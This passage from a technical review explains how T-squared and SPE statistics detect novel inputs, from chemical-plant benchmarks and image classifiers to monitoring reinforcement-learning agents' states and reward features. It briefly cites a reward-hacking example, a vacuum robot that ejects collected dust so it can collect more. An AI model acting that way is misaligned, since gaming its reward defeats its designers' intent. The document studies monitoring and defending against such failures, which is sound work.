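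A T-squared chart on the codes can catch some of these failures. In the arc example, the code for (1, -3) would be far from the normal codes, so the chart would detect it, as it detects the lot at (4, -4) in the two-variable example. But the blend of a 0 and a 1 has a code at the border between the two groups of normal codes, where the distance from the average code can be small, so both statistics can be low.

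The usual T-squared limits assume that the codes follow a normal distribution, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Suppose an autoencoder's code is a single number *c* with a standard normal distribution. A second autoencoder could use *c*³ as its code and have its decoder take the cube root first. Its reconstructions would be identical, but about 3.1% of samples from normal operation would exceed the 1% limit for T-squared.

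Setting the limit from the observed T-squared values of normal samples corrects the false alarm rate, but it does not help detect abnormal codes that fall in a gap between normal ones. Variational autoencoders add a penalty during training that draws the codes towards a Gaussian distribution, but Bouman and Heskes cite research by Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) in which some novel data still went entirely undetected.

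### Features from trained networks

An agent with a camera receives thousands of pixel values at each step. These are poor inputs for a linear model because a small camera movement changes nearly all of them. Designers can instead monitor features, the outputs of an inner layer of a trained neural network. In an image classifier, this is usually the last layer before the logits (the class scores, one for each kind of object the classifier can identify).

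Lee and colleagues introduced a widely used detector of this kind in 2018. They calculated each class's mean feature vector and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from a new image's features to the nearest class mean. This is full T-squared with a separate mean for each class, much like using a separate model for each operating mode of a plant.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, investigated why the detector worked even though the classes clearly had different covariances. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether the detector could recognise photographs of house numbers as novel. They split the network's 512 feature directions into the nine with the most variance, which explained about 70% of the total, and the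 other 503. In process-monitoring terms, the distance over the first nine is T-squared on the retained components, and the distance over the other 503 is a scaled version of SPE.

| Directions used | AUROC for house numbers | Accuracy in naming the class |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.939 | 94.1% |
| First 9 | 0.881 | 94.1% |
| Other 503 | 0.941 | 20.5% |

The directions that were almost useless for classification gave the best detection. Detection was just as good when Kamoi and Kobayashi ignored the classes and measured the distance from a single overall mean. As with the lot at (2, 2), the novelty was mostly in directions where normal data hardly varied. However, this comparison used only one network and one kind of novel image, and they chose the number nine arbitrarily.

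They combined the distance from the overall mean with ODIN, a detector based on class scores, because the distance and the class scores seemed to contain different information. In one test with a network trained on 100 classes, the novel images were of a kind not used to tune the detectors. The AUROC was 0.741 for the distance alone, 0.682 for ODIN alone and 0.863 for the combination.

### Combining the residual with the class scores

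Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the two kinds of information in a single formula. They found the principal subspace of the training features and calculated the length of a new image's residual, which is the square root of its SPE. They then multiplied this length by a constant α and treated the result as the score of an additional, imaginary class for novel images. The constant makes the average of this virtual score over the training images equal to the average of the highest real class score. The final result is the probability that the classifier would give to the imaginary class:

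ViM = *e*^(α‖*r*‖) / (*e*^(α‖*r*‖) + *e*^*l*₁ + ... + *e*^*l*_C)

where *r* is the residual and *l*₁ to *l*_C are the real class scores.

Suppose the highest class score averages 10 on the training images and the residual length averages 5, so α is 2. If an image has exactly these values and its other class scores are much lower, the formula gives about 0.5. The result rises to 0.98 if the residual length increases to 7, or if the residual length stays at 5 but the highest class score falls to 6. An image can therefore look novel because its features break the usual relationships or because it resembles no class strongly.

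Wang and colleagues tested this on classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table compares ViM with the Mahalanobis detector and with each of ViM's two components alone. "Class scores" refers to the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. BiT is a convolutional network trained only on those 1,000 classes, and ViT is a transformer first trained on a larger set of classes. The averages cover four sets of novel images.

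| Detector | BiT, textures | BiT, plants | BiT, average AUROC | ViT, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores alone | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 | 0.949 |
| Residual alone | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.960 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.962 |

On BiT, the residual detected textures much better than the class scores did, but the class scores were better for plants, which may differ from the training classes only in small details. ViM, which combines the two, was better than either alone on every set. Its advantage over the Mahalanobis distance nearly disappeared on ViT. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many novel images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, ViM missed an average of 41% of them on BiT and 18% on ViT.

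### Later tests of distances and residuals

More recent studies have found that how well the Mahalanobis distance detects novel inputs depends heavily on the network. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested it with two accurate ImageNet classifiers at a false alarm rate of 5%. It missed 31% of novel images with one network and 58% with the other, even though the second was the better classifier.

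They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If 1,024 features were independent and standard normal, nearly all the vectors would have lengths between 30 and 34. Normal features with other covariances should also have fairly constant lengths. In the second network, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Longer vectors tended to have larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the image was novel. The detector therefore missed novel images with short vectors, such as plain black images, which activate few features.

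Müller and Hein divided each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models and brought the features of the problematic networks closer to a normal distribution. In principle, however, the method can no longer detect a novelty that changes only the vector's length.

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that differences in vector length also harm the residual. They divided each vector by its length, applied a Gaussian kernel and used the kernel version of SPE. They report that this separated normal and novel images much better than the linear version. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the full kernel matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries. They avoid calculating it by approximating the kernel with explicit variables, based on either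 random waves or a small sample of training images.

The broadest comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), tested 22 detectors on networks trained on four sets of small images, and grouped the novel images by how much they differed from the training images. With fine-tuned transformers, detectors based on residuals or reconstruction errors were among the best for every degree of novelty. The kernel version did best for moderately different images, while the linear residual and ViM did well for very different ones. With convolutional networks trained from scratch, other detectors generally did better, including some that use class scores or the directions of the class means.

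Their results also conflict with Kamoi and Kobayashi's. On the convolutional networks, removing the directions with the least variance improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 of 64 comparisons. These directions may contain useful information in some networks and mostly estimation error in others. The same uncertainty makes scaled residuals risky in plants. Dividing by the length improved the Mahalanobis detector in 93% of comparisons on these networks, but it was still rarely among the best. On ImageNet models, the version with this division was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other.

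Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of the best detectors from the geometry of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. This worked from one family of convolutional networks to another, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. Designers with a new kind of network therefore need examples of novel inputs to choose a detector with much confidence.

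### Novelty that the features do not contain

Every statistic in this section depends only on its inputs, so a normal image and a novel one that produce the same features have the same T-squared and SPE, whatever the kernel, the limit or the number of directions. Suppose a delivery robot's network learned only to find the edges of the road, and its features do not change when pedestrians appear. The monitor then cannot distinguish a road full of pedestrians from an empty one.

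*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a related result for networks that are trained without labels and keep only the information their training task requires. If that task is independent of the labels that define which inputs are normal, detection is guaranteed to fail. For example, if lighting and objects are unrelated, a network that represents only the lighting in a photograph cannot be used to detect an unfamiliar object.

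The features of real networks often contain information that classification does not require. The 503 directions in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network were nearly useless for classification but still helped to detect house numbers. A later layer can lose such information. The class scores in ViM's networks are weighted sums of the features, so a change in the features that leaves every sum the same does not affect the scores. This is a likely reason why, on BiT, the best detector based only on class scores or probabilities had an AUROC of 0.869 for textures, compared with 0.977 for the residual. The residual can recover information that is in the features but not in the class scores, but it cannot recover information that earlier layers have removed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViM is limited by the quality of the network's features.

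Designers can also monitor earlier layers, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests with images of house numbers, combining the distances from all layers raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984. When Wang and colleagues added earlier layers to the Mahalanobis detector on BiT, its average AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.56, only slightly better than chance.

An autoencoder trained on the images themselves is more likely to retain information about the pedestrians, because its training objective includes every pixel. But its error is a sum over all pixels, so a distant pedestrian who covers 1% of the image may add less to the error than an unusual pattern of shadows on the road.

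## Detection rates on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Several of the tests above used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and modelled on a real process at the Eastman Chemical Company. Researchers have tried many monitoring methods on it, including T-squared and SPE, so it is the main source of measured detection rates.

### The simulated plant

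The plant makes two liquid products, G and H, from four gases, A, C, D and E. A by-product, F, also forms, and the feed contains an inert gas, B. A condenser liquefies the products in the reactor's output, and a separator then splits off the remaining gas. A stripper removes leftover reactants from the liquid, and a compressor returns the gas to the reactor. Because of this recycling, a disturbance in one unit can soon affect the others.

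The reactions release a lot of heat, and Lippi and colleagues note that the plant is unstable without feedback control, so the controllers stay on during the faults. Most studies use 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements such as flows and temperatures, 19 chemical analyses, and 11 manipulated variables, which the controllers adjust. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) leaves out the chemical analyses because only the other 33 variables have a new reading every three minutes.

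The simulator has 20 built-in faults, and many data sets add a 21st.

| Fault numbers | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Sudden step | Loss of the A feed (fault 6) |
| 8 to 12 | Random variation | Temperature of the C feed (fault 10) |
| 13 | Slow drift | Reaction kinetics |
| 14 and 15 | Sticking valve | Reactor cooling water (fault 14) |
| 16 to 20 | Undisclosed | |
| 21 | Valve fixed in position | A feed valve |

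In the standard data, the reference set has 500 normal samples covering 25 hours. Each test run has 960 samples covering 48 hours. The fault begins after eight hours, so each run contains 160 normal samples and 800 faulty ones.

With one run per fault, 160 normal samples are too few to check a false alarm rate. Even if the samples were independent, a monitor with a true rate of 1% would give no false alarms in about 20% of such runs and a measured rate of 2.5% or more in about 8%. Autocorrelation makes the measured rate vary even more. Rieth and colleagues therefore published a larger collection in 2017, with many runs of each condition and separate training and test series for both normal and faulty operation. *Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks* (2025) uses this collection. Other researchers run many simulations themselves. *Nonlinear Principal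 Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) bases each result on 500 simulations.

The standard data also cover only one way of running the plant. Reinartz and colleagues (2021) published simulations of several operating modes, with 28 kinds of fault. The plant makes equal masses of G and H in mode 1 and nine times as much G as H in mode 3, according to *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) uses these simulations to test whether a detector fitted in one mode still works in another.

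### Three faults in terms of the plant

*Explainability* (2021), a study of a deep learning monitor, reports that with 15 directions kept, T-squared detects 61.77% of faulty samples on average and SPE detects 74.72%. These averages include some faults that almost any monitor detects and others that almost no monitor detects.

Fault 1, a sudden change in the ratio of A to C in the stream that supplies both gases, raises both statistics. The recycled gas carries the imbalance around the plant, and the controllers respond by changing the separate A feed. Many flows, pressures and compositions move far from their means, which raises T-squared. The amounts of A drawn from the two feeds also no longer fit the usual pattern, which raises SPE.

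Fault 4 mainly raises SPE. The cooling water for the reactor suddenly becomes warmer, so the controller increases its flow until the reactor temperature returns to the setpoint. Most other variables then look normal, but the cooling flow is too high relative to them. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) shows a contribution plot for this fault in which the cooling flow contributes much more than any other variable. The pattern is similar to a bias in a single sensor. T-squared can also detect the fault if the model keeps a direction close to that of the cooling flow.

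Fault 3 does not noticeably raise either statistic. It is a sudden change in the unmeasured temperature of the D feed, small enough for the reactor's cooling system to absorb. Fault 9 affects the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling system. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) cites earlier researchers who found no observable change in the mean or variance of the data during these three faults. The tuned kernel model of Duma and colleagues is an apparent exception for fault 3, but it learned from examples of that fault.

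Charts that accumulate deviations over time, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM), are another way to look for small faults. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) describes combining CUSUM with principal component models as a workable way to detect them, but with a relatively long delay. In *Fault Detection using Empirical Mode Decomposition based PCA and CUSUM*, Du and Du split each signal into slow and fast components, then use such a combination to detect three particular faults.

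Many studies, including *Deep Compression*, leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, which raises the average detection rate. If a monitor detects 85% of samples on the other 18 faults and 5% on these three, including the three lowers its average from 85% to 73.6%.

### What dynamic models changed

Dynamic models add earlier readings to each sample. Russell, Chiang and Braatz studied these models in *Fault detection in industrial processes using canonical variate analysis* (2000), arguing that nobody had extensively tested how well the models detect faults. They also studied canonical variate analysis, which finds the combinations of past readings that best predict future ones.

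Lagged values alone seem to have made only a modest difference to average detection. *Explainability* gives an average detection rate of 72.35% for dynamic principal component analysis and 74.72% for ordinary SPE, but the two are not directly comparable because the dynamic model had a classifier added. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model* compares a newer time-dependent model with published results for ordinary and dynamic models, some of which come from *A comparison study of basic data-driven fault diagnosis and process monitoring methods* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2012). On a selection of faults, the newer model had almost the same detection and false alarm rates as the older ones.

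Removing the autocorrelation that remains in the statistics seems to help more. The 2013 method mentioned earlier does this, and it had the highest detection rate on 19 of 21 faults in its developers' tests.

Dynamic models also make the limits harder to set, which *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) calls the main additional difficulty. The models are larger too. In *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), parallel analysis keeps 12 directions for the ordinary model and 25 for a dynamic model with one lag.

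### How comparisons mislead

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. If a fault shifts a score by two standard deviations, a chart with a 1% false alarm rate detects 28% of the faulty samples, and the same chart with a 5% rate detects 52%. A researcher who compared the two settings as if they were two methods would conclude that the second is much better.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared five monitors on 17 faults, leaving out faults 3, 9 and 15. They set the single-variable limits three standard deviations either side of each sensor's mean. For the other monitors, they set the limit three standard deviations above the mean error on normal data. Their principal component monitor uses the reconstruction error, as SPE does. The regression monitor predicts each variable from all the others, and the LSTM is a neural network that predicts each sequence of readings. The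 table shows each monitor's accuracy, the share of all samples it classified correctly.

| Fault | Single-variable limits | Principal components | Autoencoder | Regression models | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | 85.4% | 85.8% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 87.1% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 16.4% | 65.7% | 99.7% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 49.3% | 19.1% | 19.5% | 66.1% | 20.7% |
| 19 | 42.3% | 8.9% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 22.8% |

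Separate limits on each sensor appear to perform better than principal component analysis, but 53 independent sensors with these limits would give a false alarm on about 13% of normal samples. If the test runs have the usual eight normal hours, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 16.7%, so the principal component monitor could only have an accuracy of 8.9% if it raised false alarms on at least 47% of normal samples. If the runs have no normal period, the table contains no information about false alarms. Either way, the table is weak evidence that the regression models are better at the same false alarm rate.

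The popular F1 score has a similar weakness. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of faulty samples that raise an alarm. In a standard test run, a monitor that raised an alarm on every sample would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 83% and an F1 of 0.91. The best method in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) has an F1 of 0.896. That method may still be far more practical if it raises few false alarms, but an F1 near 0.9 on this benchmark is not by itself good evidence that a monitor can tell faulty samples from normal ones.

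Researchers can also tune a monitor on the test data, by accident or for convenience. Dong and colleagues combine several small models and weight each by how accurately it classifies the test samples. Calculating these weights requires knowing which test samples are faulty, which an operator would not know.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026) tests models on 46 runs of a real industrial machine, 22 of them abnormal, and chooses each model's limit to give the best results on those same runs. The paper acknowledges that this estimates the best achievable performance. With so few runs, choosing the limit this way can inflate accuracy substantially. A detector that assigned scores at random would average about 59% accuracy with its limit chosen this way, and about one in eight such detectors would reach 65%. Choosing the best of several models inflates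 accuracy further.

Detection rates also don't show how quickly a monitor detects a fault. A monitor with a rate of 90% on 800 faulty samples could have raised no alarm for four hours and then raised one on every sample, or it could have raised an alarm at once and later missed one sample in ten. The four-hour delay would be much worse for a fault that can damage equipment within an hour.

A low detection rate can be acceptable if the first alarm is prompt. In fault 5, the condenser's cooling water changes temperature, and the controllers eventually return most variables to normal. A monitor may raise alarms at the start and then stop. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* argues that it should ideally keep raising alarms after such a recovery, because the plant is still outside its original operating conditions. An operator who has acknowledged the first alarm may care less about later ones,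 so researchers should publish both the detection rate and the delay before the first alarm.

Even the principal component baseline differs between studies, with either 33 or 52 variables and either 12 or 15 directions. The size of the reference set also varies. Dong and colleagues fit their models to 960 normal samples, while *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) uses 500. Some models fitted to 500 samples had false alarm rates of about 40%, as an earlier section described, so a weak baseline may result from poor limits rather than from the statistics themselves.

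### Neural networks and real distillation columns

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 deep learning methods and four classical ones on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and a real pilot plant with two distillation columns and 34 sensors and actuators. Every method had the same data preparation, tuning procedure and limit of 24 hours' computing. The plant's faults included clogging, overheating, instrument failures and operator errors. Some arose naturally, and the researchers caused others deliberately.

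The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulation and 0.532 on the real plant. The table shows the three sets of plant data. Its third column gives the ordinary F1 for a monitor that raises an alarm on every sample, calculated from the share of faulty samples. This is only a rough baseline, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that measures the overlap between alarm periods and fault periods.

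| Liquid in the columns | Faulty test samples | F1 with constant alarms | Average F1 | Best deep method | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.433 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.588 |
| Poly(oxymethylene) ethers | 36% | 0.53 | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.666 |

Deep learning did better on all three, but the comparison is between the best of 26 deep methods and the best of only four classical ones. No single method was best throughout. Hartung, Franks and colleagues had earlier found that methods based on reconstruction error worked best on the simulation.

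The gap between the simulation and the plant is probably smaller than the average F1 scores suggest. If five-sixths of the simulated samples are faulty, as in the standard test runs, a detector that always raises an alarm gets an F1 of 0.91 on the simulation. Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93. Poor methods can therefore score well on the simulation, and the average F1 on the plant is close to what constant alarms would give there.

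Hartung and colleagues attribute the lower scores to gradual faults, controllers that hide them, and sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulation. The noise and the gradual faults are convincing explanations, although fault 13 in the simulation is also a drift. Feedback control is less convincing because controllers also operate in the standard simulated data.

*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitors ten copies of the simulated plant together and introduces each fault into only one copy. Principal component monitoring, which is linear, detected none of the faults, while methods that follow curved surfaces detected some. The paper attributes the failure to the linear model being unable to follow nonlinear data. The fault's effect may also have been diluted, because nine-tenths of the measurements were unaffected.

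### Equal false alarm rates on a simulator and a sodium loop

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.1%. With a sample every 30 seconds, this is about three false alarms a day, compared with about 29 at a rate of 1%. The paper uses the Tennessee Eastman simulation and recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 measured channels. It adds the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both, scaled to each channel's normal range.

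The table shows the share of affected samples that the best classical detector and the best neural detector each flagged, at the second of four severity levels. The classical detectors are T-squared, principal component reconstruction, an isolation forest and a detector of sudden changes. The neural detectors are an autoencoder and an LSTM.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium loop |
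|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small setpoint changes | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Related channels shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Repeated earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A statistic that checks one sample at a time cannot detect the repeated readings, just as it cannot detect the failed data link in an earlier section.

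These results favour classical methods, while the distillation plant results favour deep learning. Different test conditions probably explain much of the difference. Blakely gave each detector one fixed configuration, which may have disadvantaged the neural networks, whereas Hartung and colleagues tuned every method. Blakely's sodium loop also ran almost entirely at steady state, and he expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products. The classical figures come from the best of four detectors, so they do not show that T-squared or SPE detected every disturbance.

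Blakely added the disturbances to existing recordings, so the controllers could not respond to them as they would in a working plant. He also set the alarm limits on data used to train the detectors and chose test periods within the training period, so the false alarm rate on later data could be higher.

As with the image detectors in the previous section, a high AUROC did not ensure good detection at a low false alarm rate. When Blakely fixed some of the sodium loop's sensors at abnormal values, the AUROC was 1.000 for principal component reconstruction, 0.992 for T-squared and 0.965 for the autoencoder. But at the second severity level, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the affected samples.

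The ranking of detectors on the simulator partly carried over to the real facility. At the 0.1% false alarm rate, the rank correlation was 0.65, and about 22% of detector pairs switched order. The detection rates did not carry over. An engineer could use the simulation to choose a few promising methods, but not to predict how many faults they would detect in a particular plant.

Alarm limits also need checking on each plant. In *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that separates equipment faults from corrupted measurements after an alarm. On data from real wind turbines, the classifier still ranked the cases usefully, but the threshold set on simulated examples no longer worked. Resetting the threshold with normal data from the turbines restored most of the separation, although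 the classifier then missed more corrupted measurements.

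## Applying the two statistics to an agent's states and reward features

To monitor an agent, designers must decide which numbers make up a sample and which past samples count as normal. Both choices are more open than in a plant, where the sensors largely determine the first and periods of good production determine the second.

### What to monitor

The simplest sample is the state. If the delivery robot's state includes its speed and the number of pedestrians nearby, a monitor of the state can detect fast driving in a crowd. It cannot detect an unusual action in a familiar state, such as accelerating towards a crossing where the policy always braked in training. If the sample also includes the action, this acceleration breaks the usual relationship between state and action, which raises SPE. Plant engineers include controller outputs in their samples for a similar reason.

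A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. If the robot brakes as usual on an icy road but slows down less, the state and action are familiar and only the result is new. Monitoring transitions is similar to adding lagged values when monitoring a plant, and it makes each sample longer.

Designers can also monitor the reward features, the quantities from which the reward function calculates its result.

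| Monitored sample | Example of novelty it can detect | Example of novelty it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State | Fast driving among pedestrians | Accelerating where the policy always braked |
| State and action | Accelerating where the policy always braked | Braking that works less well on ice |
| Transition | Braking that works less well on ice | A hazard that no sensor records |
| Reward features | An unusual combination of delivery time and distance to pedestrians | Anything the reward leaves out |

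Reward features are usually few, and a change that does not affect the reward, such as a new colour of paint on the houses, causes no false alarm. But a monitor that uses only these features misses anything the reward leaves out, such as cyclists if the designer forgot about them, so it makes sense to monitor the wider state as well. An alarm on the reward features is a direct reason to distrust the reward, while an alarm on the state alone may mean that something the reward leaves out has changed.

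### The reference set

To decide when to trust the reward, the reference set should contain the situations in which the designer checked that the reward produced the intended behaviour. These situations usually make up much less than the full training data. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random and may crash thousands of times. A monitor fitted to all this data would classify a crash as normal, just as faulty samples left in a plant's reference set hide later faults.

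The checked set may be small, because a person has to watch the behaviour or test it in some other way. Consecutive states also resemble each other, so 200 checked episodes of 1,000 steps each provide far fewer than 200,000 independent samples. With many features, these samples will give poor estimates of the low-variance directions, which is a reason to prefer unscaled SPE to full T-squared.

### A derivation for linear rewards

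For a linear reward, regression theory and some geometry explain why both statistics matter. A linear reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the designer rates *n* training states, and each rating is the true reward plus independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. A regression then finds the weights that best fit the ratings. At a new state, the variance of the estimated reward is

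σ² × [1/*n* + T²/(*n* - 1)]

where T² is the full T-squared of the new state's features, relative to the *n* training states. The first term comes from uncertainty about the average reward. The second comes from uncertainty about the weights, and it grows as the state moves away from the mean, especially in directions that varied little in training.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. Suppose such a robot has two reward features, the dust it collects and the improvement in the floor's cleanliness, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. Across 50 training states, the features had a correlation of 0.99, so the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 1.99 and 0.01.

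On an unusually dirty floor, both features might be 3. T-squared is 9.0, and the standard error of the estimated reward is 0.45σ. If the robot instead tips out its dust and collects it again, the features might be (2, -1). Both numbers are closer to the mean, but T-squared is 450 and the standard error is 3.0σ.

If the two features are always exactly equal in training, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the regression cannot determine the two weights separately. A reward equal to the first feature and a reward equal to the second fit every training state equally well. A designer could get a single answer by keeping only the principal direction and fitting the reward to the score along it. The variance formula then uses retained T-squared, which is 0.25 at (2, -1), giving a standard error of 0.16σ. The fitted reward there is 0.5, but the two rewards above are 2 and -1. The standard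 error is misleadingly small because it leaves out the direction in which those rewards differ.

SPE measures that direction. If two linear rewards agree throughout the principal subspace, the difference between their weights, *d*, must lie entirely in the residual subspace. At a new state with residual *e*, the rewards differ by the sum of the products of the entries of *d* and *e*. This sum cannot exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), so

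difference between the rewards ≤ length of *d* × √SPE

For the two rewards above, *d* is (1, -1), with a length of √2. At (2, -1), the residual is (1.5, -1.5) and SPE is 4.5, so the rewards can differ by at most √2 × √4.5 = 3, which is also their actual difference. At (3, 3), SPE is 0 and the rewards are equal.

Retained T-squared therefore determines how strongly noise in the ratings can affect the reward within the principal subspace, while SPE limits the disagreement that training could not resolve. However, *d* can be any length. For example, a reward of five times the first feature minus four times the second also fits every training state, and it equals 14 at (2, -1). SPE gives a useful limit on the error only if the designer can say how large the weights might plausibly be.

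*Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026), which adapts both statistics to quantum data, describes T-squared as a way to find samples with "abnormal leverage" inside the principal subspace. In regression, the leverage of a sample used in the fit is the quantity in square brackets in the variance formula.

### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design lets an agent represent this uncertainty and plan around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer's written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The written reward is therefore informative about the choices that arose there, but may not be informative about others.

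Let *w* be the weights of a possible true reward and φ the average total of each feature when an agent follows the written reward in training. The probability of *w* is then proportional to

P(*w*) × exp(β*w*ᵀφ) / Z(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability of *w* before seeing the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, using the feature totals each would have produced.

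This formula leads to the same residual subspace. If every possible behaviour in training keeps the features within the principal subspace, adding a vector in the residual subspace to *w* changes the true value of every training behaviour by the same amount. The exponential and Z(*w*) are then multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about weights in the residual subspace, and the agent remains as uncertain about them as it was at the start. If the agent initially gives every weight an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of τ, this uncertainty adds τ² × SPE to the variance of the reward at a new state. A planner that avoids states with uncertain rewards will then avoid states with high SPE.

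Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target. The designer's training map contains dirt and grass, and the written reward favours dirt. The test map also contains lava, which the written reward does not penalise. A robot that maximises this reward drives through the lava, while the robot that uses inverse reward design goes around it.

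Another test map has joint novelty. In training, two sensors always agreed about which squares were targets. On the test map, one sensor indicates a target on some squares where the other indicates grass. The written reward depends on only one of the sensors, so a robot that maximises it goes to these squares. A robot that uses inverse reward design goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

Scaling is also a problem for a lava indicator, which would be zero in every training state and so have a standard deviation of zero. Plant engineers often delete constant columns to avoid dividing by zero, but here that would remove the only feature that identifies the danger. Designers should keep such features and set a minimum standard deviation, so that any departure from the constant raises SPE.

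### Where nonlinearity breaks the argument

The limit on the difference between two rewards fails if the rewards are not linear in the features. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's true reward rises with the amount of cleaning up to 3 standard deviations above the mean, but falls beyond that because heavy cleaning damages the carpet. If no training state went beyond 3, a linear reward fits them all. At (5, 5), the linear reward is 5, while the true reward could be -3. SPE is 0, so the limit would imply that the two rewards agree. T-squared is 25, which would raise an alarm, but it cannot limit the size of the error.

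A nonlinear reward can also be wrong between familiar states. If the designer checked the reward only on very clean and very dirty floors, the mean lies between them. Both statistics are near zero there, even though the designer may never have checked the reward at that point.

Many learned rewards come from neural networks that end in a linear layer. The derivation applies to errors in that layer's weights if the features before it are meaningful, but they may not be. In the example that introduces Lavaland, a trained classifier identifies the terrain, and lava causes it to output an arbitrary class. If it classifies the lava as dirt, the reward features look normal, and only a monitor of the camera image or of earlier features could raise an alarm.

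### Three systems in use or under test

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector for agents that play Atari games. The detector reduces the 512 features in the policy network's last hidden layer to 50 principal components and groups the reference states by the action the policy chose. Each group has its own mean and covariance. For a new state, the detector calculates T-squared relative to each group and takes the smallest value. A false alarm rate of 5% gives a limit of 67.5, from the chi-square distribution with 50 degrees of freedom.

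The detector never tests the other 462 directions. In process monitoring terms, it has a T-squared chart for the retained components but no SPE chart, so a state can go undetected however far it is from the principal subspace. Zhang and colleagues found that detection generally improved when they kept more components, which they interpret as evidence that directions with little variance contain useful information. Kamoi and Kobayashi reached the same conclusion for image classifiers.

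The limit is also only approximate. Zhang and colleagues argue that the smallest distance still follows the chi-square distribution, but the distance to the nearest group is never greater than the distance to a state's own group. Even with perfect estimates of the means and covariances, the false alarm rate would therefore be at most 5%, and lower if the groups overlap. The detector also uses the nearest group regardless of which action the policy chose in the new state, so it monitors states rather than state-action pairs.

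They also run the detector while the agent is still learning. Here their basic version uses all 512 features, which covers every direction. A more robust version, which estimates the covariance from the most tightly grouped subset of the data, still uses 50 components because it takes a lot of computation. They suggest that the lost information may be one reason the robust version sometimes does worse during training.

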